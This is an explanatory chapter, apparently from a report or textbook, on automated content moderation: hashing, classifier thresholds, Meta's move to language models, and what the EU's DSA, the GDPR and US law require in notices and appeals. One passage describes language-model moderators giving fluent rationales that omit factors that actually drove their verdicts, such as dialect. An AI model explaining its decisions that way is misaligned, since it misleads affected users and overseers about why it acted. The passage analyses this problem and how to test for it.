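# Transparency, explanation and human oversight of automated content moderation

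## How platforms make automated decisions about content

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, shows to fewer people or leaves alone, and which accounts it suspends. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. An automated content decision is one that software makes wholly or largely by itself, often before anyone has reported the post.

Automated moderation grew in stages, according to a 2026 history by the digital-rights group EFF. The first tools were spam filters, keyword blacklists and systems for recognising known images of child abuse, and for years their use stayed fairly narrow. In 2017 Facebook wrote that it had begun using AI against violent extremist content. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent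 before any person saw it. The 2020 pandemic then reduced the human workforce while social media use rose, and platforms added automation that they kept afterwards. By 2024 machines were making most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that rules on disputed decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

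Software makes mistakes, and a user whose post disappears may not know why. Lawmakers and advocacy groups have demanded disclosure, reasons for decisions, human involvement and a right of appeal. Some of these demands are now binding under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. How much they can achieve depends on what a platform can find out about its software's decisions and where in the process people can still influence the outcome. This section follows a post on Instagram as an example because Meta publicly documents the steps of its system.

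### From upload to appeal

One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned an image that a user posted to Instagram for Brazil's breast cancer awareness month. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, under the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Software removed the post even though it was within Meta's rules, which generally prohibit uncovered female nipples but make an exception for educational and medical purposes.

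A platform may first compare a new image with a bank of images it has already ruled on. To make the comparison fast, software reduces each image to a short string of digits called a hash, or fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example in which software shrinks the image, turns it grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The resulting 25 digits are the fingerprint. Meta's PDQ function produces 256 binary digits, and the documentation of one free version on the software directory pkg.go.dev recommends treating two images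 as a match if no more than 31 of the digits differ.

A new picture with fingerprint *h* matches the bank if the bank holds a fingerprint *h′* with *d*(*h*, *h′*) ≤ *ε*, where *d* measures how far apart two fingerprints are and *ε* is a limit that the platform picks. A looser limit catches more cropped or recoloured copies but also more innocent pictures. The method takes no account of what pictures mean. Ofcom notes that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a near-identical copy in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot risks removing the correct version too.

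A match produces a precise record of which stored image the upload matched and the distance between the two fingerprints. The record doesn't include the reason the stored image was in the bank, and one person's mistake in adding an image can cause many wrongful removals. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the software removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

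If the breast cancer image matches nothing, the platform next runs a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Engineers train it on many examples that people have already labelled. A separate enforcement system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and less certain cases go to the review teams. A platform might, for instance, delete everything that scores above 0.95 for nudity and queue everything between 0.6 and 0.95 for review.

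People choose those cut-off points and can change them. In its first response to the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, for content from Israel and Gaza in every language. This made the classifiers less likely to miss violating posts, but it also led to what the Board called "drastic removal of non-violating content".

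The only explanation a classifier can supply is the name of a rule and a number. Engineers can estimate afterwards which words or pixels affected the number most, but this doesn't give users a reason they could argue with. In the breast cancer case, a nudity classifier detected the nipples but did not detect the words above them. Meta later improved its software's detection of such text, which in 30 days of early 2023 helped send to human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

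A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, instead reads a post together with the written rule and gives a verdict. It can take the medical exception into account because the exception is in the text it receives. It can also write a rationale, for example that the image shows nipples but its caption places it under the exception for health education. The Oversight Board thought in 2024 that generative tools might explain enforcement to users better than older tools had.

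Such a rationale may not describe how the model reached its verdict, even though it reads as if it does. A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the model generates a rationale to fit an answer it has already given. Asking for the rationale first helps somewhat, because the verdict then draws on it. But the verdict also draws on the rest of the input, and the rationale may omit something that mattered, such as the writer's dialect or a name in the post. Training does not solve this problem either, because it can reward verdicts that agree with human labels and explanations that people find convincing without checking those explanations against the computation inside the model. A model trained on past human decisions may have absorbed reviewers' habits, including some that conflict with the rule, but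 its rationales will still cite the rule.

Changing one feature of a post and running it through the system again can show whether the rationale omitted something that affected the decision. Suppose the original rationale mentioned only a threat, but replacing slang with standard English changes the decision from "remove" to "keep". Then the slang helped produce the original decision, and the rationale omitted it. Unlike a user who has only one notice, the platform can run this test thousands of times. The rationale is still somewhat useful to that user because it commits the platform to a specific rule and a specific reading of the post, both of which the user can dispute.

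Posts that the software does not decide on go into a queue for human review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes how posts are automatically sent to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. According to Meta (2024), the order of the queue depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on users' reports, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts. Software now handles some reports without human involvement, and each human decision is used to train it. The ranking makes sense for preventing harm, but it does less for someone whose obscure post the software wrongly removed, because nothing about that post is urgent.

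Platforms may take milder action than deleting content. When the Oversight Board took up a video of hostages whom Hamas had kidnapped on 7 October 2023, Meta restored it behind a warning screen, which limited it to adults and removed it from recommendations. The Board objected that platforms demote some content in this way without any explanation. Platforms also penalize accounts as violations accumulate, and automation works so fast that an account can be disabled before anyone has reviewed the violations.

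The final steps are the notice and the appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that people can appeal unless there are extreme safety concerns, and that the company restores some posts when it finds the mistake itself. On the Board's recommendation, Meta added a way for users to explain what they had meant. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and eight in ten users who appealed chose to give an explanation this way. Of those, one in three chose "it was a joke", and one in five said they had wanted to raise awareness. A person does not always review the appeal. Classifier scores led to both the removal of a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and the rejection of the user's appeal.

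### Two kinds of error

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content that broke no rule, as happened with the breast cancer post. A missed violation, or false negative, is content that broke a rule and stayed up. The Board considered one such case, a Polish Facebook post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems did not detect the call to suicide.

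A moderation system can be very accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong in most of the cases where it acts, because violations are rare. Suppose a platform has 1 billion posts a day, of which 0.1 percent, or 1 million, break a certain rule. Its software catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999 million. That makes 900,000 correct flags and 999,000 wrong ones. Precision is the share of the posts acted on that did break a rule. If the platform acts on every flag, its precision is 900,000 out of 1,899,000, or about 47 percent, even though the software has judged almost 99.9 percent of all posts correctly.

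More generally, if *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent posts that it flags, precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing the inputs changes the picture quickly:

| Case, at 1 billion posts a day | Correct flags | Missed violations | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900,000 | 100,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
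| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 700,000 | 300,000 | 99,900 | 88% |
| Original threshold, but 1% of posts break the rule | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the wrong flags but triples the number of missed violations. The classifier is equally good in the first and last rows, but its precision is nearly twice as high in the last because the violation is more common. Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's quality.

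In late 2025, Meta began publishing its global precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 percent and 92 percent, respectively, for the end of the first half of 2026. Meta has said both that about one removal in ten was wrong and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. These figures describe the same mistakes, and both can be true because Meta removes less than 1 percent of what people post. The second figure allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter.

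### Where people stand in the system

Platforms often respond to worries about automation by pointing to the people involved, but it matters which people they mean. Some decide individual cases, either from the review queue or on appeal. Others monitor the system through error rates and samples, and can step in when something goes wrong. A third group writes the rules, sets the thresholds, approves new models and can switch the system off. Engineers and lawyers often call these roles "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". Human review means a person re-examining a particular decision. Human oversight means people supervising the system as a whole, with the power to correct, change or stop it. The second and third groups carry out this oversight.

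Human oversight at one stage of moderation does not make up for its absence at another. Reviewers correctly reversed the removal of the Colombian cartoon in 98 percent of appeals, but nobody responded by taking the image out of the bank. In the Al-Shifa case, people at Meta deliberately lowered the thresholds, but nobody examined the individual video.

### Meta's move to language models

For years, Meta used software to decide clear cases and sent many of the doubtful ones to human reviewers. In 2026, it also began sending doubtful cases to language models.

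In May 2025, Meta said that language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture as one of these vendors. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta employs thousands of contract reviewers and did not say how many it would cut.

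In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta committed to comparing each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, requiring specific accuracy benchmarks, deploying a model only once it had consistently done better than current methods, and monitoring it afterwards. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the highest-risk decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Most of these jobs are human oversight. Meta promised that users could still appeal the removal of an ordinary post, but did not promise that a person would decide the appeal.

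Meta said that in early results, one tool found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating the most-targeted celebrities fell by over 80 percent. Meta also said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

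In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers. According to Heise's summary of that story, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year and said the money would help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the motive and pointed to quality, saying its tests since March had shown the models making 13 percent fewer errors than people and finding 10 percent more violations.

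Some employees disagreed. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that, according to one insider, the models still removed or hid harmless posts and there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Heise's summary adds a complaint that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta rejects. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they include no numbers. They still bear directly on Meta's promise to deploy only what performs better, because that promise depends on measuring performance well.

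Outsiders cannot inspect that measurement. "13 percent fewer errors" is a relative figure, given without the reviewers' own error rate. If reviewers get 10 cases in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong; if reviewers get 2 wrong, the models get 1.74 wrong, which is too small an improvement to matter much. The models could also do worse than people in some languages or dialects while doing better on average. Readers cannot tell from the claim about sexual solicitation whether the software and the review teams looked at the same posts, and Meta did not say how many legitimate messages its login-theft tool blocked. It is also unclear which model was tested. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and the summaries of the *Financial Times* story do not link the test results to either.

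Meta itself decides what counts as a moderation error. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's labellers re-examine a sample of the posts it acted on, covering most but not all kinds of enforcement. Sometimes two labellers review the same post, with a third to break ties. The published figure therefore measures how often Meta's second review agrees with its first. The language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, and Meta tests them against its experienced reviewers. If reviewers regularly misread a slang term, a model can learn the misreading and be marked correct when it repeats it.

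Meta also changes how it estimates the amount of harmful content on its platforms. In the third quarter of 2025 its estimates for nudity and graphic violence rose, which it attributed largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then announced that AI would help make these estimates from the next reports onward. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. The models may well have done so, but nobody outside the company can tell a real fall from a change in measurement.

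The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the March plan with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues expected real benefits if it worked, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the models fail) across different cultures and conflict zones. To settle the argument between Meta and its employees, outside researchers would also need a sample of the posts, with the models' and reviewers' verdicts on each, so that they could label the posts afresh.

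## What laws and principles require platforms to tell users and the public

Meta chose which results to publish about its new language models. For years, platforms had the same freedom over nearly everything they disclosed about moderation. Advocacy groups tried to limit this freedom with voluntary principles, and the EU later limited it by law.

Both sets of rules aim for clarity, explainability and accessibility. Clarity means that readers can understand the platform's rules and tell what it has done. Explainability means that people affected by a decision can find out why it was made. Accessibility means that people can find and use this information, whatever their language, age or disability. EU law often uses "easily accessible" more narrowly, to mean that a document is easy to find.

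### The Santa Clara Principles

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles. Under these three principles, companies should publish how much content they remove, tell users why, and let them appeal. Twelve major companies have endorsed them, including Apple, Google, Reddit and Meta. In 2021 a broader coalition published a longer version, which also includes milder measures such as demotion and covers automation in much more detail.

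The 2021 version calls for precise rules in one central place, with examples of what the company allows, removes and demotes. It says notices should identify the post, cite the specific clause it broke and state how the company detected it. Users should also know when automated tools made or assisted a decision, and should have "a high level understanding of the decision-making logic". They should get rules, notices and appeals in the language or dialect they use on the service. Notices should also stay available after a suspension, since users can't read messages inside an account they are locked out of.

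Companies should also publish the main criteria their automated systems use and the systems' success rates, including how these rates change over time and differ between languages. They should disclose whether they take part in shared hash databases, where one company's mistaken entry can lead others to remove the same picture.

Under the principles, companies should use automation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy, but the coalition set no figure, so each company can decide that its own software qualifies. Nobody can penalise a company that endorses the principles and then ignores them. The coalition also said it had not designed them as a template for regulation.

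### What the DSA requires platforms to publish

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turned many of the same demands into legal duties, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The duties depend on a company's size and role, and are heaviest for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries of every size. Their terms and conditions must describe any restrictions on what users post and the procedures and tools used for moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review". The language must be clear, plain and unambiguous. A sentence such as "we use technology to keep our community safe" would hardly meet this standard. A platform would come closer by writing that software checks every image for nudity, removes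 near-certain violations and sends doubtful ones to reviewers. Very large platforms must also provide a short summary of their terms.

Companies must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. It is less clear whether this duty covers a change in how strictly software applies the terms. For example, when Meta lowered its classifier thresholds in 2023, it removed many more posts from Israel and Gaza under the same written rules.

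Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. Among other things, the report must describe any automated moderation, its precise purposes, its safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. They must also disclose how many people moderate in each language and their qualifications.

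The law does not define accuracy, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a standard template that platforms have had to use for data from July 2025 onward. The template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as a classifier. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that were right, and recall is the share of violations that the system caught. In the earlier example of 1 billion posts a day, accuracy was almost 99.9 percent but precision was only 47 percent, so a platform that published only its accuracy would look nearly perfect.

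Recall is also hard to measure. A platform can estimate precision by re-examining posts it removed, but for recall it must also search for violations among the posts it left up. The template calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which does not specify how to measure it, and leaves platforms to describe their own methods, without which the figures are of little use. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that in the first reports to use the template, Facebook put its accuracy at 100 percent and its recall at 52 percent, while YouTube gave a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content.

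Two of the most useful comparisons are optional. Platforms should describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, but only "where possible". They may also report the accuracy of their human reviewers, which Meta left out of its claims about its language models.

### What platforms must tell an affected user

Statistics do not tell a user why a particular post disappeared. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, a web page for the public, promises that platforms must explain why they removed a user's content. But "explain" can refer to three different things:

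- A rule explanation names the rule that the post broke.
- A content explanation identifies the part of the post that broke the rule, and why.
- A model explanation describes how the software reached its output.

For the breast cancer image that Instagram removed, the rule explanation would be "adult nudity". A content explanation might be that five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples and the platform saw no medical purpose. A model explanation might give the classifier's score, the cut-off, and the regions of the image that raised the score most. A user could dispute the content explanation by pointing to the words "Breast Cancer", but could do little with the score.

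Article 17 requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts a post or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. This covers removal, demotion, suspension and loss of payments. The statement must contain at least the following:

| Part of Article 17(3) | What the platform must state | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | None |
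| (b) | The facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone's report prompted the decision | Content, in part |
| (c) | Where applicable, the use of automation to find the post or make the decision | None |
| (d) | For allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground | Rule and content |
| (e) | For a breach of the terms, the clause and why the content breaks it | Rule and content |
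| (f) | How to contest the decision, through the platform, a dispute settlement body or a court | None |

The DSA therefore explicitly requires a rule explanation. It also requires a content explanation in effect, because a platform can hardly explain why a post breaks a clause without describing something in the post. However, the DSA never states that the platform must quote the offending words. It requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and to let the user contest the decision effectively. "Reasonably possible" leaves room for argument about how much detail a platform must give when it sends millions of notices a day.

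The DSA does not entitle users to an explanation of how the software weighed their post; part (c) covers only whether the platform used automation. Regulators have a stronger right under Article 40, which lets them require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the most significant criteria their recommender systems use to pick and rank posts in a feed, and the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria.

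A classifier's output is enough for a rule explanation but not for a content explanation. For a content explanation, the platform also needs something like a reviewer's note or a language model's rationale, though such rationales have weaknesses.

Article 17 does not require platforms to send a statement if they lack the user's contact details, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising, or if they are carrying out an order from a court or public authority. It also does not apply when a platform ranks a post low only because its software predicts that few people will want to see it. Users can't easily tell this kind of low ranking from a demotion for breaking the rules.

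Platforms owe less explanation to people who report illegal posts than to people whose posts they remove, so missed violations get less explanation than wrongful removals. Under Article 16, the platform must tell people who report a post what it decided, whether it used automation and how they can challenge the outcome. It does not have to give reasons at that stage. Someone who had reported the Polish post about the transgender flag as illegal could have received a refusal without reasons.

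Article 24(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send their decisions and statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements from eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025, and found late, missing and contradictory entries. The entries don't include the posts, so researchers can count how often platforms cite a rule but can't check whether they applied it correctly.

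### Two notices for one post

Suppose a resident of a small town posts this on a social network: "If the council cuts down the oaks on Mill Lane, I'm going to kill somebody. Meeting Thursday at 7, bring banners." The software removes the post as a threat. An inadequate statement of reasons might read:

> Your post goes against our Community Guidelines on safety, so we have taken action. We use a combination of technology and people to keep our community safe. Learn more in our Help Centre.

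An adequate one might read:

> On 3 March 2026 we removed your post beginning "If the council cuts down the oaks". The removal is permanent and applies in all countries. Nobody reported the post. Our software found and removed it, and no person has looked at it. We removed it under section 2.1 of our Community Guidelines, which bans statements of intent to kill or seriously injure a person. You wrote "I'm going to kill somebody", and we read this as a statement of intent. Section 2.1 allows figures of speech, but we saw no sign that this was one. If we misread you, you can tell us what you meant. You can complain to us free of charge until 3 September 2026. You can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, or go to court. These links explain how.

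| Required element | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction (a) | "Taken action", which could mean deletion or demotion | Permanent removal in all countries |
| Facts (b) | None | Identifies the post; nobody had reported it |
| Automation (c) | A general remark about technology and people | Software found and removed the post, and no person saw it |
| Rule (e) | "Safety", which could cover dozens of rules | Section 2.1, on threats |
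| Why the post broke it (e) | None | Quotes the words and gives the platform's reading of them |
| Ways to contest it (f) | A general help page | Three routes, with a deadline for the first |

A resident who receives the inadequate notice can only protest in general terms, and may not even know which post caused the trouble. With the adequate notice, the resident can reply that the phrase was an exaggeration and that the rest of the post announces a peaceful meeting. The sentence about figures of speech probably goes beyond what Article 17 requires, but it may be the most useful part because it shows the resident which argument could win.

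Even the adequate notice does not explain how the classifier reached its result. The classifier might have responded to the word "kill" alone, or given extra weight to the resident's earlier violations. The notice justifies the removal under the rule, and that justification could be reasonable even if it played no part in the classifier's calculation.

### What data protection law adds

A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

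The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score it disclosed to her even suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the dispute asked what a proper explanation had to contain.

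The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the system had used and challenge the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company therefore did not have to give her the algorithm. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

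Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The judges ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in each case. A national law can't exclude in advance all explanations that would reveal trade secrets.

Applying the ruling to moderation could make notices more informative. A platform that suspends an account might have to explain that its software counted four earlier violations and would not have suspended the account with only three. The user could then contest one of the four. The words "actually applied" also matter for LLM moderation, because a fluent rationale that omits a factor behind the verdict would not describe the procedure the platform followed.

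However, this right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. It does not apply if a human had real involvement in the decision. Losing an account that provides someone's income might well qualify, but removing one joke probably would not. Courts have begun to apply the test to platforms. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X. The platform had made his account harder to find after its software misclassified a post about EU plans to combat child abuse material, and the court treated this restriction as an automated decision with a significant effect.

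The two laws therefore complement each other. The DSA requires platforms to give users a reason for almost every restriction, even minor ones, while the GDPR entitles users to know more about how the software works, but in a smaller number of serious cases.

### Disabled users, minors and speakers of smaller languages

A user who relies on a screen reader can't use a notice that marks the offending part of a photograph with a red box but has no text description. The DSA deals with disability mainly through voluntary codes of conduct. Article 47 requires the Commission to encourage codes that make services "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust" and make the information the DSA requires easy to find and understand. The codes were due to apply by August 2025, 18 months after the DSA took full effect. Article 17 requires clear and comprehensible statements of reasons but sets no technical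 standard for making them work with assistive software.

Article 14(3) requires a service aimed mainly at minors, or used mostly by them, to explain its terms and restrictions in a way they can understand. It doesn't cover a general social network that has millions of teenage users but even more adults. Article 17 has no separate standard for children, so a 14-year-old may receive the same notice as an adult. Where the GDPR applies, it requires plain language "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child".

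The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of every EU country where they operate, but Article 17 does not specify a language for the statement of reasons. Under the Santa Clara Principles, notices should be in the language of the post or of the user's interface. A platform that wrote to a Latvian speaker in English would find it hard to argue that the notice was "easily comprehensible", as the DSA requires, but the DSA does not settle the question.

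Platforms must report their software's accuracy only for the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic or Turkish, though millions of people in the EU speak them. According to EFF, a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic. If such data led a classifier to misjudge posts by Moroccan families in France, the required figures would not show it.

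The template has gaps even for official languages. Its language figures exclude violations that appear only in an image. If the breast cancer post had appeared in Portugal, it could have been left out of the figures for Portuguese, even though the software's error was missing the Portuguese words. The European Commission also counts moderators as competent in a language from level B2, or upper intermediate. Someone at that level can follow most ordinary writing but may miss slang or irony, and moderation decisions often depend on these.

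### Cost and help to evaders

Critics object first that these duties cost too much for what they achieve. YouTube alone removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. If a person spent one minute writing a reason for each, the work would take almost 17 million hours, or about 35,000 people working full time for the quarter. No platform would do this, so users would get standard phrases. The money spent sending them could have gone to better classifiers or more reviewers, which might prevent more wrongful removals than notices could correct. A platform can also cut its costs by removing less, which leaves more violations up, or by writing vaguer rules that make any notice easy to justify.

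Platforms can reduce the burden of explaining their decisions by having software write the notices. Their records already contain the rule, the date, the restriction and whether a person was involved, so adding these to a message takes little work. This works well for rule explanations but less well for content explanations, where someone must read the post or the platform must trust a generated rationale. The DSA also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or assets from publishing the yearly report and filing in the database. They must still send statements of reasons. The benefit of explanations also depends partly on whether users behave differently after reading them, which researchers have tested in experiments.

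Critics also warn that explanations help people evade the rules. A scammer who learns which phrase led to a removal can change it and try again. Publishing scores makes this easier. If a message scores 0.97 and the cut-off is 0.95, the scammer can test small changes and keep those that lower the score, whereas the removal alone gives much less guidance. Similarly, in image matching, someone who knows how far a copy must differ from a stored fingerprint knows how much to alter it.

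The DSA limits how much user notices can help evaders by leaving out explanations of the model. Under Article 40, platforms give regulators details of how their systems work, and they may withhold sensitive security details from their published audits and risk assessments if regulators get the full versions. Most ordinary users need to know which rule the platform applied and to which part of the post, and they gain little from seeing a model's score. Even without notices, evaders can learn a good deal by posting variations and seeing which ones are removed.

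This answers only part of the objection, because an explanation about the content can also reveal which phrase to avoid. The exception for bulk content covers only deceptive commercial material. Harassment campaigns and networks of political propaganda accounts seem to fall outside it, so platforms must give their participants reasons too. In such cases, a platform might rely on the words "reasonably possible" in Article 17 to describe the violation without quoting every phrase its software detects, but how much it may leave out is unsettled.

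### Compelled speech in the United States

In the United States, requirements to explain moderation decisions can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts about its own services. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts can uphold such a requirement if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

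In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to restrict how large platforms moderate political and other speech. The Texas law also required platforms to notify users of removals, explain the reason and allow an appeal. The Florida law required platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" for each decision within seven days, along with a thorough explanation of any algorithm that had flagged the post. The DSA does not require platforms to explain the algorithm to every affected user in this way. Florida also let users seek up to $100,000 in damages per claim.

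Two federal appeals courts disagreed about these duties in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit found Florida's duties probably unconstitutional. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and the court reasoned that the risk of enormous damages for explanations that were not thorough enough would discourage them from moderating at all. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas duties. It held that the relevant burden under *Zauderer* is on protected speech, so the expense of sending more notices was not enough to invalidate them.

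In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. Platform trade groups had challenged the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. The justices told those courts to consider, for each kind of service covered, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. The majority also wrote that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange posts in a feed under their own standards. That helps platforms argue that having to justify each choice burdens their speech.

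*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports to the state rather than notices to users. A 2022 California law required large platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and to give figures on their enforcement. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce them and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal costs. The law's duties to publish terms of service remained in force. New York passed a similar reporting law in December 2024, and X sued over it in June 2025.

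The constitutional question about individual notices therefore remains open in 2026. *Moody* vacated the two conflicting appellate rulings and replaced them with a test. A state that copies the DSA's reports could face the objection raised in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which could apply to categories such as hate speech.

Platforms have a serious case against being required to send users notices explaining moderation decisions. A newspaper does not have to write to everyone whose letter it rejects, and a state attorney general who dislikes a platform's politics could search its explanations for grounds to sue. Supporters of notices reply that the platform applies its own rule and describes it in its own words. Many platforms already promise users notices and send them in the EU, which makes it harder to claim that notices are unworkable. However, a company's willingness to speak doesn't give the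 state a right to compel it to.

Whether a law requiring explanations would survive under *Moody* depends largely on what platforms must explain. "We removed this post under section 2.1" is a fact about the platform's own conduct, and software can supply it easily. "This post is hateful because it demeans immigrants" is a judgment that many people would dispute. A full account of the algorithm is the most burdensome to provide, and large damages for an incomplete account give platforms a reason to leave posts up. A law that required platforms only to name the rule and the restriction, without damages for each faulty notice, would have the best chance, but users would not learn which words had caused the removal.

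## What laws and principles require on human review, appeals and equal treatment

A clear notice helps a user challenge a moderation decision, but the challenge achieves little if nobody considers it. EU law lets software make the first decision about almost any post and usually requires human review only after someone complains. Stricter rules apply to copyright and terrorist content, and data protection law limits automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

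### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The DSA does not require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose when software made a decision, which presupposes that software is allowed to make it.

Article 20 requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Online platforms must run a free electronic complaint system and accept complaints for at least six months after each decision. Users can challenge removals, demotions, suspensions and loss of payments. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform left it up, so someone who had reported the Polish post about the transgender flag as illegal could have contested a refusal to remove it. The small companies that are exempt from the yearly report are also exempt from this duty.

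If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give the user reasons for the outcome and mention other ways to seek redress. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

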